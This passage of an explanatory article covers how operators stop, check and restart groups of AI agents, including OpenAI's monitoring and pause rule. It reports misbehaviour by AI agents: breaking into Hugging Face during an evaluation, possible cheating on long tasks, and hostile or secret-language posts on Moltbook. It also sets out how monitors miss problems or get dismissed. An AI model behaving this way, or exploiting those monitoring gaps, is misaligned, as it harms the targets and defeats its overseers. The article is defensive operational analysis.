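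Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, with mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the market closed. In March 2020, US exchanges paused for 15 minutes on four days after falls of 7 percent, and the market did not reach the next threshold of 13 percent on any of those days. Neither case shows what prices would have done without a halt, but a wide gap between thresholds may make the first pause more likely to work. A timed pause is less useful for AI agents than for traders, because traders can read the news and reconsider, while stopped agents resume with the same contexts unless someone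 has changed them.

### Wrong stops

If the behaviour is rare, even an accurate circuit breaker can stop more unaffected groups than affected ones. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 groups a day and 0.1 percent of them, or 10 groups, are affected. A circuit breaker that detects 95 percent of affected groups will stop about 9.5 of them. If it also stops 1 percent of the other 9,990 groups, it will wrongly stop about 100, and only about 9 percent of its stops will be correct.

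The table compares this rule with two alternatives, also using invented rates.

| Rule | Correct stops a day | Wrong stops a day | Affected groups missed | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check: 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Higher threshold: 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 8 | 10 | 2 | 44% |
| Two independent checks that must agree, each with 95% detection and 1% false alarms | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

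Adding a second check usually helps less than it appears to, because the two checks are rarely independent. If both use the same model or the same logs, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The second check also takes time, and an affected group may keep running until it finishes.

The single check makes about 10.5 wrong stops for each correct one, but it is still worth using if a correct stop prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm as a wrong stop causes. Operators can reduce the harm from wrong stops by responding in stages. The first alarm might block messages between agents but let them continue their own work, and a second alarm or a person's decision might stop them altogether.

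Real use can also show that a rule was based on a false assumption. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, studied 347 tasks completed over eight days by a single agent system. One rule was meant to cut off tasks that reached 12 steps, on the assumption that long tasks were failing. But tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 92.5 percent of all tasks, and failed tasks were shorter on average than successful ones. Deng disabled the rule.

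This small test of one system measured whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that cheated throughout a long task might still count as successful. The result is good evidence against using length to predict failure but provides little evidence about using it to detect harmful behaviour. An operator can check for this kind of mistake by running a new rule for a while without letting it stop anything, then reviewing which groups it would have stopped.

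### OpenAI's rule for alerts

An operator can send the alert to a person instead of stopping a group automatically, and require a pause unless that person can clear the alert. OpenAI adopted a rule like this after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing.

OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity. As of 26 August 2026, OpenAI was still developing a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. It was also building a way to stop evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

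On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. Under the new rule, an alert serious enough to page them would lead to a pause unless they could show it was false. But the two half-hour periods, if used in full, would take an hour. At the July board's early growth rate, ten affected agents would become about 38 in that time.

False alarms are also a problem for this kind of rule. The single check in the table would produce about 109 alerts a day, which would take about 55 hours of staff time at half an hour each. Ten alerts in a row would all be false about 40 percent of the time, and after that a responder might dismiss the next alert too quickly.

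OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the attack, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitors would recognise unfamiliar behaviour. Staff would also have had to interpret the alert correctly.

### What resumed after the Moltbook outage

An outage at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is an example of a large group stopping and restarting. The site went offline around the end of January 2026 because of a security breach and returned on 3 February with every agent's login reset, so people had to reconnect their agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) treated the outage as a natural experiment and compared posts from before and after. Li puts its length at about 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper's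 methods section are nearly 68 hours apart.

| Subject | Share of posts before | Share of posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 20.1% | 28.0% |
| "My human", meaning the agent's owner | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Consciousness | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Secret languages | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Hostility towards humans | 0.43% | 0.06% |

The way agents met barely changed after the restart. New posts led to 87.7 percent of first contacts, compared with 85.9 percent over the whole 14-day study. Requiring everyone to log in again did not prevent mass posting. On 5 February, two days after the site returned, four accounts posted more than 118,000 comments.

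Li argues that hostile posts fell because they depended on people prompting their agents, and that those with something to promote reconnected fastest. This is plausible, but the outage had no comparison group. Promotion had already risen from 13 percent of posts at the site's launch to 21 percent on 31 January, so even without the outage it might have kept rising and interest in the other subjects might have faded.

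The evidence on who returned first is also inconsistent. Moltbook agents normally check the site on a schedule, so Li treats irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. By this measure, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours showed human influence. But Li writes elsewhere that agents running on a schedule resumed before people re-engaged. The outage is therefore reasonable evidence that a group can return with different behaviour, but weaker evidence about why. It gives operators a reason to watch for new problems after a restart, as well as the original one.

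### Restarting the group

The operator should clear or replace whatever kept the behaviour going, then test the result before reconnecting anything. Lu recommends checking the configuration and reviewing any saved material the agents will reuse. According to The Vanguard USA, the October guidance also tells operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms are working.

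The operator can test the remaining files by giving them to fresh agents in an isolated copy of the system. If each agent had a 10 percent chance of adopting the old behaviour from those files, at least one agent in a test of 30 would adopt it 96 percent of the time. The same test would almost certainly miss a behaviour that one agent in 10,000 starts unprompted, so a clean result shows only that the files are probably safe.

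After that, the group can return in stages. An operator might restart 50 agents, then 500, then the rest, with a lower threshold for stopping them than in normal operation. The early stages should include the kinds of task that led to the problem, and each should last longer than the behaviour previously took to appear. On OpenAI's July board, the behaviour took about 19 hours to appear, so a one-hour trial would have missed it.

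OpenAI restored work more gradually after the attack. It first blocked all outbound network access from the agents' environments, then approved each kind of work separately. Even lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations did not restart automatically. The quarantined agents seldom need to return, because new ones can take over their tasks.

Restarting a group of agents should require more authority than stopping it. Any responder should be able to stop a group on their own, because a wrong stop usually wastes some working time, while a wrong restart can repeat the incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the October guidance leaves the decision to resume with an organisation's leadership. In August, OpenAI said it would clarify who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve their return. A sensible rule would also require approval from someone whose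 work doesn't depend on the results of the run.

Whoever approves the restart also needs to know what the agents were doing. OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know this when evaluations resumed on 7 July.
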